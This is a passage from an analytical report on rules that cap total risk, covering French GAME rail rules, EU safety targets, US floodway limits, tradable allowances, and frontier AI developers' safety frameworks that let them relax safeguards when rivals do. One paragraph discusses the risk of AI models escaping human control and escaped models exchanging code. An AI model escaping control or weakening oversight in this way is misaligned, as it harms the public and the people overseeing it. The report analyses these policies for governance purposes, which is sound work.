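Across the network, passenger deaths fall from 10 to 8, but deaths at level crossings rise from 4 to 5. The new trains therefore meet a rule that counts only passengers but break one that protects each group separately. Total deaths rise from 6 to 9 on the northern line, although they fall from 14 to 13 across the network. Passenger deaths on the northern line rise from 4 to 5, but the rate falls from 4 to 2.5 per 100 million journeys. If the network's total was 12 five years ago, the new total of 13 is lower than today's but higher than it was then.

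The guardian can also use a forecast as the baseline, comparing the future with the new trains to the future without them. This is often the fairest comparison, but it gives the company a reason to predict that the old trains will become more dangerous. The guardian should settle all four choices before it sees a proposal, because a company can often find some combination under which its proposal passes.

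### Globally at least as good

French engineers use a rule against increasing overall risk, called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* (globally at least as good), or GAME, *globalement au moins équivalent* (globally at least equivalent). A 2017 decree applies GAME to metros, trams and similar public transport. A new system, or a modified part of an old one, must be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as what already exists, or as comparable systems elsewhere. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to apply the decree.

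The word "globally" lets a stronger piece of equipment, or an operating measure such as more frequent maintenance, make up for a weaker piece of equipment elsewhere. But nobody may offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as collisions and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. STRMTG's reasons are that collective accidents are severe and that the public is particularly averse to them.

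Suppose a new metro's weaker brakes add one expected death per decade from collisions, while its platform doors prevent three deaths from falls onto the track. Total expected deaths drop by two, but the guide doesn't allow this trade-off. The builders could instead compensate for the brakes with signalling that keeps trains further apart.

The guide also gives a tram no credit for lives saved by taking people out of cars. If it did, the builders of a tram that saved ten lives a decade this way could leave out precautions that would have saved nine and still argue that the city had become safer. STRMTG expects that such arguments would make future systems less safe.

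Whoever proposes a system must prove that it doesn't raise global risk. If they do this by comparing it with an existing system, they must show that they have found every difference between the two, and they must describe the whole new system, not just the differences. For projects that need authorisation, an independent body evaluates the method of proof and the state approves the safety file. Proving that each subsystem is safe isn't enough, because every system has its own interfaces, and the trouble at Talerddig also arose at interfaces. STRMTG considers a purely numerical proof unsuitable for a whole system, so in practice the proof relies more on engineering argument than on calculation.

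The existing system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. Two years without an accident is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. A system that averages one serious accident every 20 years has about a 90% chance of going two years without one, and a system twice as dangerous has about an 82% chance. Near-accidents are more common, so their absence gives the guardian stronger evidence. The proposers must also address or justify any gap between the old system and current technical standards, so the required level of safety tends to rise over time. France applies the same principle to automated road vehicles that carry passengers, and STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) is the guide for them.

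*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that the European risk-assessment regulation for railways lets a company justify a change in three ways: by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the change with a similar reference system, or by analysing the risk explicitly. The French GAME principle (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "globally at least equivalent") was the forerunner of the second option. A French decree of 2012 also requires every change on the national rail network to leave overall safety at least equivalent to what it was before.

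### The European rail targets

GAME and the European regulation both examine one change at a time. To monitor total risk, the EU compares each country's accident record with that country's earlier record. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Ex-post evaluation CSM CST* (2022), lawmakers wanted to reassure the public about safety when they opened the railways to new operators, which might have little experience.

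Each country has a national reference value for each of several groups, including passengers, staff, level-crossing users and trespassers, and another for everybody together. Each value is a rate of harm per distance travelled, based on accidents in 2004–09, with a serious injury counted as a tenth of a death. A common safety target is the worst level that the EU accepts from any country. It equals the highest national reference value or ten times the European average, whichever is lower.

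Every year the agency applies a four-step test, which it describes in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2023):

1. It compares the country's latest year with the reference value.
2. If the latest year is worse, it takes a weighted average over five years and allows this to exceed the reference value by up to 20%. If the country still fails, the agency leaves out its worst recent accident, provided that accident was more severe than any in the 2004–09 data.
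3. It checks whether the country has failed the second step before in the last three years.
4. It checks whether significant accidents have become more frequent.

A country with a "possible" deterioration must explain it to the European Commission. If the deterioration is "probable", the country may also have to submit a plan to improve safety. The 2023 assessment found possible deteriorations in Czechia, Germany, Portugal and Slovakia, and no probable ones.

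The 20% allowance and leaving out an exceptional accident keep the test from reacting to bad luck. But leaving out such an accident suits a guardian looking for a trend better than one that fears a catastrophe. The train crash at Tempi in Greece killed 49 passengers in 2023, about 90% of all passenger deaths on the EU's railways that year, according to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025). If Greece had no accident as severe in 2004–09, the test could leave that crash out.

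A more serious problem is the age of the baseline. Railways have become much safer since 2004–09, so a country that improved and then slipped back can still pass. To test the effect, the European Union Agency for Railways repeated the first two steps of its 2020 assessment with reference values from 2013–17. Countries failed 31 times, including 14 times on the two measures of passenger safety, compared with 11 times, never on passenger safety, under the official values. Only 3 of the failures were the same. Some of the new failures may be chance, since the test is more likely to fail a country when the number of casualties is low, but the choice of baseline clearly affects the result a great deal. The agency's *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2026) still lists outdated reference values as a known weakness.

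### Small increases and growing traffic

Risk can also rise when everybody obeys the rule. Suppose a guardian approves any change that raises the risk by no more than 2%, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure a smaller effect. If each change starts from the level the previous one left, 35 changes of 2% each multiply the risk by $1.02^{35}$, or almost exactly 2.

Testing the total against a fixed baseline would detect this. With an allowance of 20%, as in the European test, the first nine changes would pass and the tenth would fail, because $1.02^9$ is about 1.195 and $1.02^{10}$ is about 1.219. But a fixed baseline goes out of date. The European Union Agency for Railways has therefore suggested updating the reference values every year, for instance by using the six years before the five under assessment.

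This would catch the country that improved and then slipped back, but it would miss a slow rise. If risk grew by 2% a year, each five-year average would be only about 11.5% above the average of the six years before it, so the country would stay within the 20% allowance every year while its risk doubled in 35 years. A guardian could avoid both problems by letting the baseline fall but never rise. The guardian would have to average the baseline over enough years that a lucky spell didn't set an impossible standard.

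The total can also rise because activity increases. If the risk of death is 1 in 10 million per journey and people make 100 million journeys a year, 10 people die. If traffic doubles and the risk per journey stays the same, 20 die. A limit on the rate permits this, whereas a limit on the total would require the railway to halve the risk per journey.

The better measure depends partly on who bears the risk. A passenger deciding whether to take a train cares about the risk per journey, but someone who walks over a level crossing every day faces twice as many trains when traffic doubles. But under a cap on railway deaths, every new passenger counts as an added danger, even one who used to make the same journey by car and is now safer. A cap on deaths from all kinds of transport would avoid that, but no railway company could be responsible for meeting it.

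### Whether rail deaths have fallen

Total deaths on the EU's railways fell by 40%, from 1,245 in 2010 to 750 in 2024, according to Eurostat figures that exclude suicides. Almost two thirds of the people who died in 2024 were on the tracks without permission, and only 16 were passengers. But deaths rose from 683 in 2021 to 841 in 2023, which Eurostat suggests was because traffic returned after the pandemic. A limit on deaths relative to traffic, rather than on total deaths, could have permitted that rise.

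The targets probably contributed only a little to the long decline. The European Union Agency for Railways concluded that their effect was mostly indirect, as one of many inputs to national safety plans. For 2014 to 2019, countries should have written 31 reports explaining a deterioration, but the agency could find only 17. About three quarters of those 17 attributed the result at least partly to the method, and 59% concluded that safety hadn't really deteriorated. In interviews, only one country said explicitly that a bad result had led it to spend more on safety. The agency also ran a programme in 2014 and 2015 to help countries with weak records, but by 2020 it had no evidence that safety had improved more in those countries than elsewhere.

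However, the test costs less than €100,000 a year, not counting the collection of accident data. The agency puts the cost of a railway death at €3.3 million, so the test would pay for itself by preventing one death every 33 years.

### A ban in the floodway and a budget beside it

American flood rules combine a ban on any increase in flood levels with a limited allowance for increases. They are based on the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The floodway is the river channel and the nearby land that must stay clear to let this flood through. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), nobody may build or add earth there without an analysis showing that flood levels won't rise at all.

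Builders in the flood fringe, which lies outside the floodway, don't need such an analysis. Engineers draw the boundary between the two so that the flood would rise by no more than a foot even if development filled the whole fringe. Where a river has official flood levels but no floodway yet, a builder must show that the project, together with all existing and expected development, will raise the flood by no more than a foot.

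Suppose twenty landowners each want to build something that raises the flood level by half an inch. A ban on any increase blocks all twenty projects. A rule that lets each project add up to an inch permits them, but it also permits twenty one-inch projects, which together raise the flood level by 20 inches. A shared budget of 12 inches for the combined rise permits the twenty half-inch projects, which use 10 inches, and blocks the twenty one-inch projects.

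The guardian also has to decide who may use the budget. If it goes to whoever applies first, landowners will hurry to build and latecomers will get nothing. Flood mapmakers avoid this race by assuming from the start that everyone in the fringe will build. Some of the budget goes unused if some owners don't build, but no landowner has to know what the neighbours are planning.

The ban in the floodway has exceptions. Under a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw, a community can apply for approval to exceed the limits, but it must evaluate alternatives that would stay within them.

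It is harder to tell whether these rules have held down flood damage. They limit the height of the water, but damage also depends on what is in its way. If the number of houses in the fringe doubles, the flood may rise by less than a foot and still do far more harm. The federal flood insurance programme has paid more than $88 billion in claims since 1968, according to Circle of Blue, a news organisation that covers water, but that figure doesn't show how much damage floods would have done without the rules.

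Circle of Blue argues that the ban makes flooding worse by obstructing projects to restore rivers and wetlands. In Wisconsin, the county wants to stabilise the banks of Bostwick Creek and plant vegetation. Proving that this won't raise the water has delayed the work by months and added about $8,000 to its cost, partly because the flood maps date from 1982. Conservationists elsewhere in the state abandoned two projects after learning that the rule applied. These cases show that the rule can stop useful work, but they don't show how much flooding the work would have prevented. A bill in Congress would let communities allow restoration projects in the floodway to raise the water by up to a foot, a limit like the one in the fringe, as long as no nearby insurable buildings are affected.

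### Allowances that the parties can trade

A guardian can also set a budget that caps the total, divide it into allowances that the parties can trade, and penalise any party that exceeds the allowances it holds. The EU's carbon market works this way.

For example, two factories each emit 10 units of a gas, and the guardian wants a total of 12. It gives each factory 6 allowances. Cutting a unit costs the first factory $2 and the second $6. If each cuts 4 units, they spend $8 and $24, or $32 together. But the first factory can cut 8 units for $16 and sell its 4 spare allowances to the second for $4 each. The sale covers the first factory's costs, and the second spends $16. The cuts cost half as much in total, and emissions are still 12 units. The guardian doesn't have to ask the factories about their costs, so they have no reason to misreport them.

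This works if harm depends only on total emissions, as with carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. But suppose a different gas harms people living near each factory, and the harm equals the square of that factory's emissions. Two factories that emit 6 units each do harm of $36+36=72$. After the trade, they emit 2 and 10 units, and the harm rises to $4+100=104$.

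Trading is even less suitable when safety depends on the weakest link. Suppose two landowners own neighbouring stretches of the levee around a town, and each must build to 3 metres. The river rises above 3 metres in 1% of years and above 2 metres in 5%. If one landowner pays the other to build to 4 metres and builds only to 2, the average height is still 3 metres, but water comes in over the lower stretch and the town floods five times as often.

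Whether trading works can also depend on what the allowances measure. If either of two subsystems can bring down the whole system by failing, and their failures are rare and independent, the system's probability of failure is roughly the sum of theirs. The owners can then trade allowances measured as probabilities of failure. If one subsystem's limit rises from 0.5% to 0.7% and the other's falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, the total stays at about 1%. The landowners' metres don't add up in this way because both stretches of levee face the same flood.

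### Protecting a level that may be wrong

A no-increase rule permits the present level of risk, whether or not that level is acceptable. If two countries have equal traffic but one has 100 railway deaths a year and the other has 10, the rule allows the first to continue at 100 but forbids the second to rise to 11. The European reference values have this effect because each country is judged mainly against its own past record. The common safety target was supposed to restrain the worst performers, but it equals the worst country's reference value because no country's value exceeded ten times the European average. The agency calculated that between one and five countries, depending on the group at risk, would have exceeded a limit of five times the average.

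GAME partly avoids this problem, because STRMTG does not accept an unsafe system as the reference for a new one. But the rule applies only when somebody builds or changes a system, so an unsafe tram line can keep running as it is. It may even stay unsafe for longer if its owner puts off improvements to avoid having to meet current standards.

The rule can also block changes that are worth their risk. Suppose a faster timetable would save passengers time worth €5 million a year and add 0.1 expected deaths. At the European agency's figure of €3.3 million per death, the added risk costs €330,000. A guardian minimizing total cost would approve the timetable, but a strict no-increase rule would forbid it.

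Offsets weaken this objection. If the company can prevent 0.1 deaths a year by spending €1 million on barriers at level crossings, it can run the new timetable without raising the total, and the passengers' gain still far exceeds the cost. The objection is stronger where the rule covers a small area or a single measurement, because there may be nothing nearby to improve in exchange. A county that wants to restore a creek can't offset an extra inch of water there by lowering the water in another valley.

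Despite these drawbacks, a no-increase rule lets the guardian avoid some difficult judgements. To find the lowest total cost, the guardian would have to put a value on lives, time and wetlands, and people who bear the risk may reject its figures. Under the rule, it only has to find out whether risk would rise. The rule also gives some protection to people who would bear a new risk without sharing in the benefits, if the guardian counts their risk separately. If it counts only the total, a company can still put them in more danger as long as it reduces the danger to others by at least as much.

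## Risk measured against what competitors already do

With a no-increase rule, the guardian normally chooses the baseline, such as a particular year or an existing metro line. But a rule can also use a moving baseline, which depends on what other parties are doing now. Suppose a factory may discharge waste as long as this does little extra harm to a river. If its neighbours kill most of the fish, the factory's waste can do less extra harm, so the rule permits more of it.

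The best-documented case is frontier AI development. Many developers have published safety frameworks that state which safeguards they will apply once a model becomes dangerously capable. These include filters that block requests for help with weapons, and security against theft of the model. Some developers also allow themselves weaker safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. They justify this by citing marginal risk, which is how much one model changes the risk relative to a baseline.

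The result depends heavily on which baseline developers use. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon without AI, a 5% chance with the most helpful model on the market, and a 5.2% chance with a new model. The new model adds 4.2 percentage points against the pre-AI baseline but only 0.2 against the post-AI one. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they meant.

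### What the developers allow themselves

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

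OpenAI has the most explicit clause, which it added to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. The clause still seems to apply. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further, but in September *Path to Astra* still directed readers to the 2025 version.

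Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the comparison with competitors. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) says the company considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept less security than it recommends if similar models have the same level. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the same version set a higher security standard for misuse risks.

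The other three companies were less explicit in the 2025 frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed. Microsoft considered how much help a model gives beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon made a similar comparison with public research and tools, which might include other models. Meta counted a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither is necessary for it, so neither reaches the threshold. The same problem arises with the two factories, where each one's waste is lethal on its own.

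Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It would loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it made this exception much wider, so that it could consider weaker safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

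In February 2026, Anthropic used its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* to drop its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

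Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires some procedural checks if Anthropic finds that AI poses a high risk industry-wide but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. The company must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument that its contribution is small plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it.

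Anthropic also makes promises about models that could automate AI research, and these tie it to competitors in the other direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own development until it can. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will require itself to make a strong case for safety. But it is released from the promise to match the others if even one competitor lacks such a case.

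### The reasons for it

If anybody can download a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon, blocking the same help in another model may achieve very little. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected release limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk. Anthropic argued in 2025 that it would add little risk in that situation. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. They consider marginal risk, the difference a model makes to the total, a sensible measure in general, because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, which makes the total harder to estimate. Williams and colleagues also point out that safeguards take time and money, which gives a company in a race a commercial reason to lower them, though no framework mentions this.

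In February 2026 Anthropic added the argument that if careful developers pause to improve safety while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument is serious, but it gives much less support to weakening a safeguard that the company already has and is able to keep than to continuing development.

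### What a developer would have to know

To justify weaker safeguards this way, a developer has to show that a rival's model is dangerously capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would hardly change the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably show any of this.

Developers find even their own models hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections because it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. It would know less about a competitor's model, and public test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own. Safeguards are harder still to judge from outside, since companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can achieve the same protection. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its promises about competitors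 apply. A developer that overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards.

Whether the total would stay the same depends on the kind of harm. Suppose ten groups a year want help with a weapon, but only four know about a rival's unprotected model and can run it. If a better-known company drops its safeguards, the other six get help too. The original four may also gain, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone. Misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from having both.

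The number of accidents grows with the number of users. Suppose bad medical advice from a poorly protected model kills one user in 10 million each year. A rival with 100 million users then causes 10 deaths a year. If a company with 400 million users adopts the same safeguards, it adds 40 more, although its model is no more dangerous per user than the rival's. Total deaths would stay the same only if all those users would otherwise have used the rival's model.

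The argument is weakest for loss of human control over AI. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models could make each other's behaviour worse or exchange code. Google DeepMind's framework is consistent with this concern in one respect. It lists competitors' models among the considerations for deployment safeguards against misuse, but not for deployment safeguards on models that could automate AI research. It still allows the comparison when setting security for those models.

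### How everyone can pass while the risk rises

Even if a developer assesses all of this correctly, the total risk could still rise. Suppose five developers have similar models, and strong safeguards cost each of them 10 units more a year than weak ones. If all five have strong safeguards, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%. The first model with weak safeguards raises this to 3%, because attackers now have a model they can use. Each additional one adds 0.4 percentage points, because some attackers can use it who couldn't use the others.

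| Developers with weak safeguards | Global risk | Added by the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 0.4 |

Four of the developers have a policy that lets them weaken their safeguards if this adds at most 0.5 points to the risk at the time. If $R(k)$ is the global risk when $k$ developers have weak safeguards, the test is

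$$R(k+1)-R(k)\le 0.5.$$

As long as everybody is careful, none of the four may weaken its safeguards, because the first to do so would add 2 points. Then the fifth developer, which has no such policy, weakens its safeguards. Each of the other four now passes the test and can save 10 by doing the same, so they all do. Together they add 1.6 points, more than three times what the policy allows each. This is tipping, as with the airlines, except that here one party's conduct leads the others to reduce their protection. Williams and colleagues call it a race to the bottom, because the least responsible developer sets the baseline for the industry.

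The change is also hard to reverse. If the fifth developer restores its safeguards, the risk falls only to 4.2%. The other four originally used the fifth developer as their excuse, but each can now point to the remaining three instead and correctly say that its own weak safeguards add just 0.4 points.

The test fails because it measures a developer's marginal contribution as if everyone else's conduct were fixed, when developers that use the same test respond to one another. The fifth developer's decision adds 2 points directly and 3.6 once the others have reacted.

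A fixed baseline keeps developers from weakening their safeguards one after another. Suppose each developer has to compare its model with a world in which nobody has weak safeguards, whatever its rivals have done since. The test is then $R(1)-R(0)\le0.5$. Weak safeguards add 2 points by this measure, so any of the four careful developers would fail the test if it weakened its own, and the risk stays at 3%.

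OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer helps less. Suppose four developers block 95% of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks 50%. If all four had a clause like OpenAI's, this promise alone would let them drop to 51%. They would have to stay above the fifth, but if it later dropped to 30%, they could follow it to 31%. OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would have to prevent this. Whether it could depends largely on whether a company measures the increase from before or after the first developer weakened its safeguards.

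The total can also rise without any sudden defection, which Williams and colleagues call the boiling frog. If each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, small permitted steps accumulate, like the successive 2% changes in the last section. The total rises faster when several developers take such steps in parallel. A developer can also split a large step. A model that adds 2 points exceeds a limit of 0.5, but four releases that add 0.5 each will pass. A limit on the combined increase per year would close that loophole if someone could measure the combined increase.

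Developers sometimes do more than their policies require. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind, while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause followed a security incident and early signs that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival released an equally capable model with weak protection, the situation the clause covers.

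### A small share of a large risk

Even when a party correctly estimates that it would add little to the existing risk, that may not excuse adding it. A laboratory that handles viruses carelessly doesn't become safe when another careless laboratory opens nearby. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its precautions because a competitor has killed more passengers. They acknowledge that biosecurity researchers occasionally reason this way about a virus that several laboratories already study, but those laboratories work under strict regulation. The French GAMAB rule also compares a new system with existing ones, but builders can't choose an unsafe system as their reference.

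Courts sometimes reject the argument too. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of the owners liable. A developer that recognised a danger and later weakened its protection against it could be in an even worse position, because it couldn't claim the harm was unforeseeable.

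There are also only a few frontier developers. If five of them contribute equally to a 10% chance of catastrophe, each is responsible for about 2%. Few people would accept a 2% chance of catastrophe from one company just because four others were each adding as much.

Dividing the total like this can overstate what one developer adds. Suppose each of three developers independently has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance is 87.5% with three developers and 75% with two, so the third adds only 12.5 points, about a seventh of the total. With a 1% chance each, the third developer adds almost a third of the total. If all the models rest on the same technology, they may all be dangerous or all be safe, in which case another one adds even less. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the marginal test most lenient when the danger is greatest.

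If the odds were as bad as 50%, the developers would also be endangering themselves. Each might gladly stop if it trusted the others to stop too, like the airlines when screening costs between 180 and 200. They would then need reliable information about one another more than penalties. The marginal test makes an agreement to stop harder to reach, because under it each developer treats the others' recklessness as fixed, when that is what they need to change.

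Some developers would reply that they build dangerous systems because they expect to improve the odds of a good outcome, not because the marginal risk is small. For instance, they may expect to do safety research that only a company at the frontier can do. They should defend that claim directly and show that the research requires them to accept the extra risk. Anthropic has at least committed to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms even if its marginal contribution is limited.

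### A date, a ceiling or a common limit

One remedy is to tie the baseline to a date. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example. Competitors can't shift either date. But both companies use the date to decide whether a model is dangerous, and that alone doesn't prevent them from relaxing its safeguards later because of a rival. To stop the slide in the example, the dated baseline has to apply to safeguard decisions too.

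A baseline fixed at a past date can require a company to keep blocking information that anyone can already get from a free model. Over time, it also becomes harder to estimate what people could have done with the old tools. Such a baseline also doesn't limit the total risk as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer's carefully protected model adds 0.4 points to the baseline risk, and the effects add up. Five developers then add 2 points and twenty add 8, though each stays below a limit of 0.5. Alaga and Chen therefore recommend that developers name the baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable.

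An absolute ceiling addresses total risk directly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want each developer to state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Outsiders could then see when the developer had weakened its standards. They graded twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Developers tended to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The companies may be reluctant to commit to a limit, but defining one is also difficult because nobody has good data on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

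The effect of a ceiling also depends on whose risk it covers. A developer can always obey a ceiling on the risk from its own models, as in Anthropic's earlier commitment, by withdrawing them if necessary. A ceiling on global risk is harder for one company to obey. If the ceiling in the example is 2%, the four careful developers can do nothing to comply once the fifth has raised the risk to 3%. If it is 3.5%, exactly one of the four can weaken its safeguards without exceeding the ceiling, so each has a reason to do so before the others, like landowners competing for a limited rise in the flood level.

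The three developers with the most explicit policies say they want something like a common limit that would bind all developers. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant organisation provides a similar level of protection. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety case of every relevant developer, with governments harmonising their standards. OpenAI says it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

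Laboratories could agree to raise a common limit once each had shown that its safeguards were adequate for the next step. The limit would then change in response to evidence of safety, whereas a baseline set by what competitors already do shifts when one of them becomes less careful.

A common limit also needs a common measure. OpenAI wants compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, but capability is hard to reduce to one number. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, but it misses much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Under a limit on perplexity, laboratories could rely more on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. The American banks may have done something similar when they reduced the risks that the Federal Reserve tested and became more exposed to other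 risks.

Global risk depends on each model's safeguards, the number of its users and the number of developers as well as on capability, so even a perfect measure of capability would not measure global risk. An agreement also has to include the developers most likely to break it. In the example, strong safeguards everywhere would keep the risk at 1%, but each developer could save 10 by quietly weakening its own, so somebody would have to inspect them. If the fifth developer never joins, the other four can hold the risk at 3% but can't bring it back to 1%.

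## Who guards global risk, and what the guardian wants

Someone has to enforce a common limit. So far, this report has assumed that the guardian sometimes lacks information or tools but has no interests of its own. Real guardians have budgets and reputations, and often depend on the parties they oversee for information, money or political support. A guardian is therefore another party whose own risk can conflict with global risk, whichever of the three aims it has.

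### Blame for the wrong mistakes

In a 2006 article, the social scientists Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell distinguished societal risk, which is danger to people and the environment, from institutional risk, which is danger to the organisations that manage societal risk and to the legitimacy of their rules. If a bridge might collapse, its users face a societal risk, while its inspectors face an institutional risk because a collapse could lead to a public inquiry and resignations. Rothstein and colleagues argued that pressure on regulators to be open and accountable can increase institutional risk by exposing failures that no regulator could entirely avoid.

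Michael Power, a professor of accounting, warned in the 2004 pamphlet *The Risk Management of Everything* that experts who must answer for every mistake start to protect their own reputations. For instance, they qualify their opinions so heavily that the opinions are of little use.

Suppose a guardian has to approve or refuse a new activity. The activity brings society a benefit of 10 if it is safe and does harm of 100 if it is dangerous.

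| | Activity is safe | Activity is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardian approves** | Society gains 10 | Society loses 100, and everybody knows who approved it |
| **Guardian refuses** | Society misses a gain of 10, and few people notice | No harm occurs, but the guardian can't prove that it prevented any |

If $p$ is the probability that the activity is dangerous, society gains on average from approval when $10(1-p)>100p$, or when $p$ is below about 9%. Suppose the guardian takes all the blame for the harm but gets only a tenth of the credit for the benefit. It then approves only when $1-p>100p$, or when $p$ is below about 1%. It therefore refuses activities with a probability of danger between 1% and 9%, although society would gain on average from approving them. If it got no credit at all, it would refuse any activity that might be dangerous.

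A guardian that refuses too much can leave the whole less safe. If it refuses a new signalling system that would replace a more dangerous one, the more dangerous system stays in use. People are less likely to blame the guardian for accidents on the old system, because it never had to approve that system.

When an activity is already under way, the same concern for reputation can make the guardian act too late. Suppose closing a sound bank costs society 10, while leaving a bank open until it collapses costs 100. Society gains from closing the bank once the chance of collapse exceeds about 9%. But everyone can see that the guardian chose to close the bank, and afterwards nobody can show that it would have failed. Suppose the guardian expects blame of 10 for any closure and 20 for a collapse, because most of the blame for a collapse would fall on the bank's managers. It then waits until collapse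 is more likely than not.

Something like this happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, wanted the plant to shut down by the end of 2001 so that its owner could look for cracks, but they agreed to let it run until February. During the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the staff had agreed to wait largely to spare the owner money.

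### A duty to watch and no power to prevent

After the 2008 financial crisis, American, British and European lawmakers proposed councils that would watch for risks to the whole financial system. None of the proposals the IMF reviewed in 2010 would have let these councils make rules. The IMF used a model to ask whether a duty to watch such risks would by itself change how regulators behave.

The model is about forbearance, or letting a weak bank continue when closing it would be better. One agency lends to banks that run short of cash, while another insures deposits and can close a weak bank early. Both lose reputation when a bank fails, and both want to protect their own funds. As the bank's need for cash grows, the lender becomes stricter because it has more money at stake. The insurer becomes more lenient because the lender's money reduces what the insurer might have to pay depositors.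 Each agency ignores the other's losses, which creates an externality between two parts of the guardian.

If both agencies must also consider the system as a whole, they become even more reluctant to let a large, well-connected bank fail, because its failure makes other failures more likely. They become stricter with small banks, whose chances of survival are worse when the large one is in trouble. Merging the agencies reduces excessive forbearance, at least for moderate cash shortages, because a single regulator bears both kinds of loss, though it is still softer on the large bank.

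The IMF concluded that regulators need ways to stop banks from becoming dangerous, such as capital surcharges, levies or limits on certain activities. The model doesn't measure how real regulators behave, and leniency can be the right choice when a shock hits the whole economy. But a regulator that fears blame for closing a bank may be too quick to believe that such a shock has hit.

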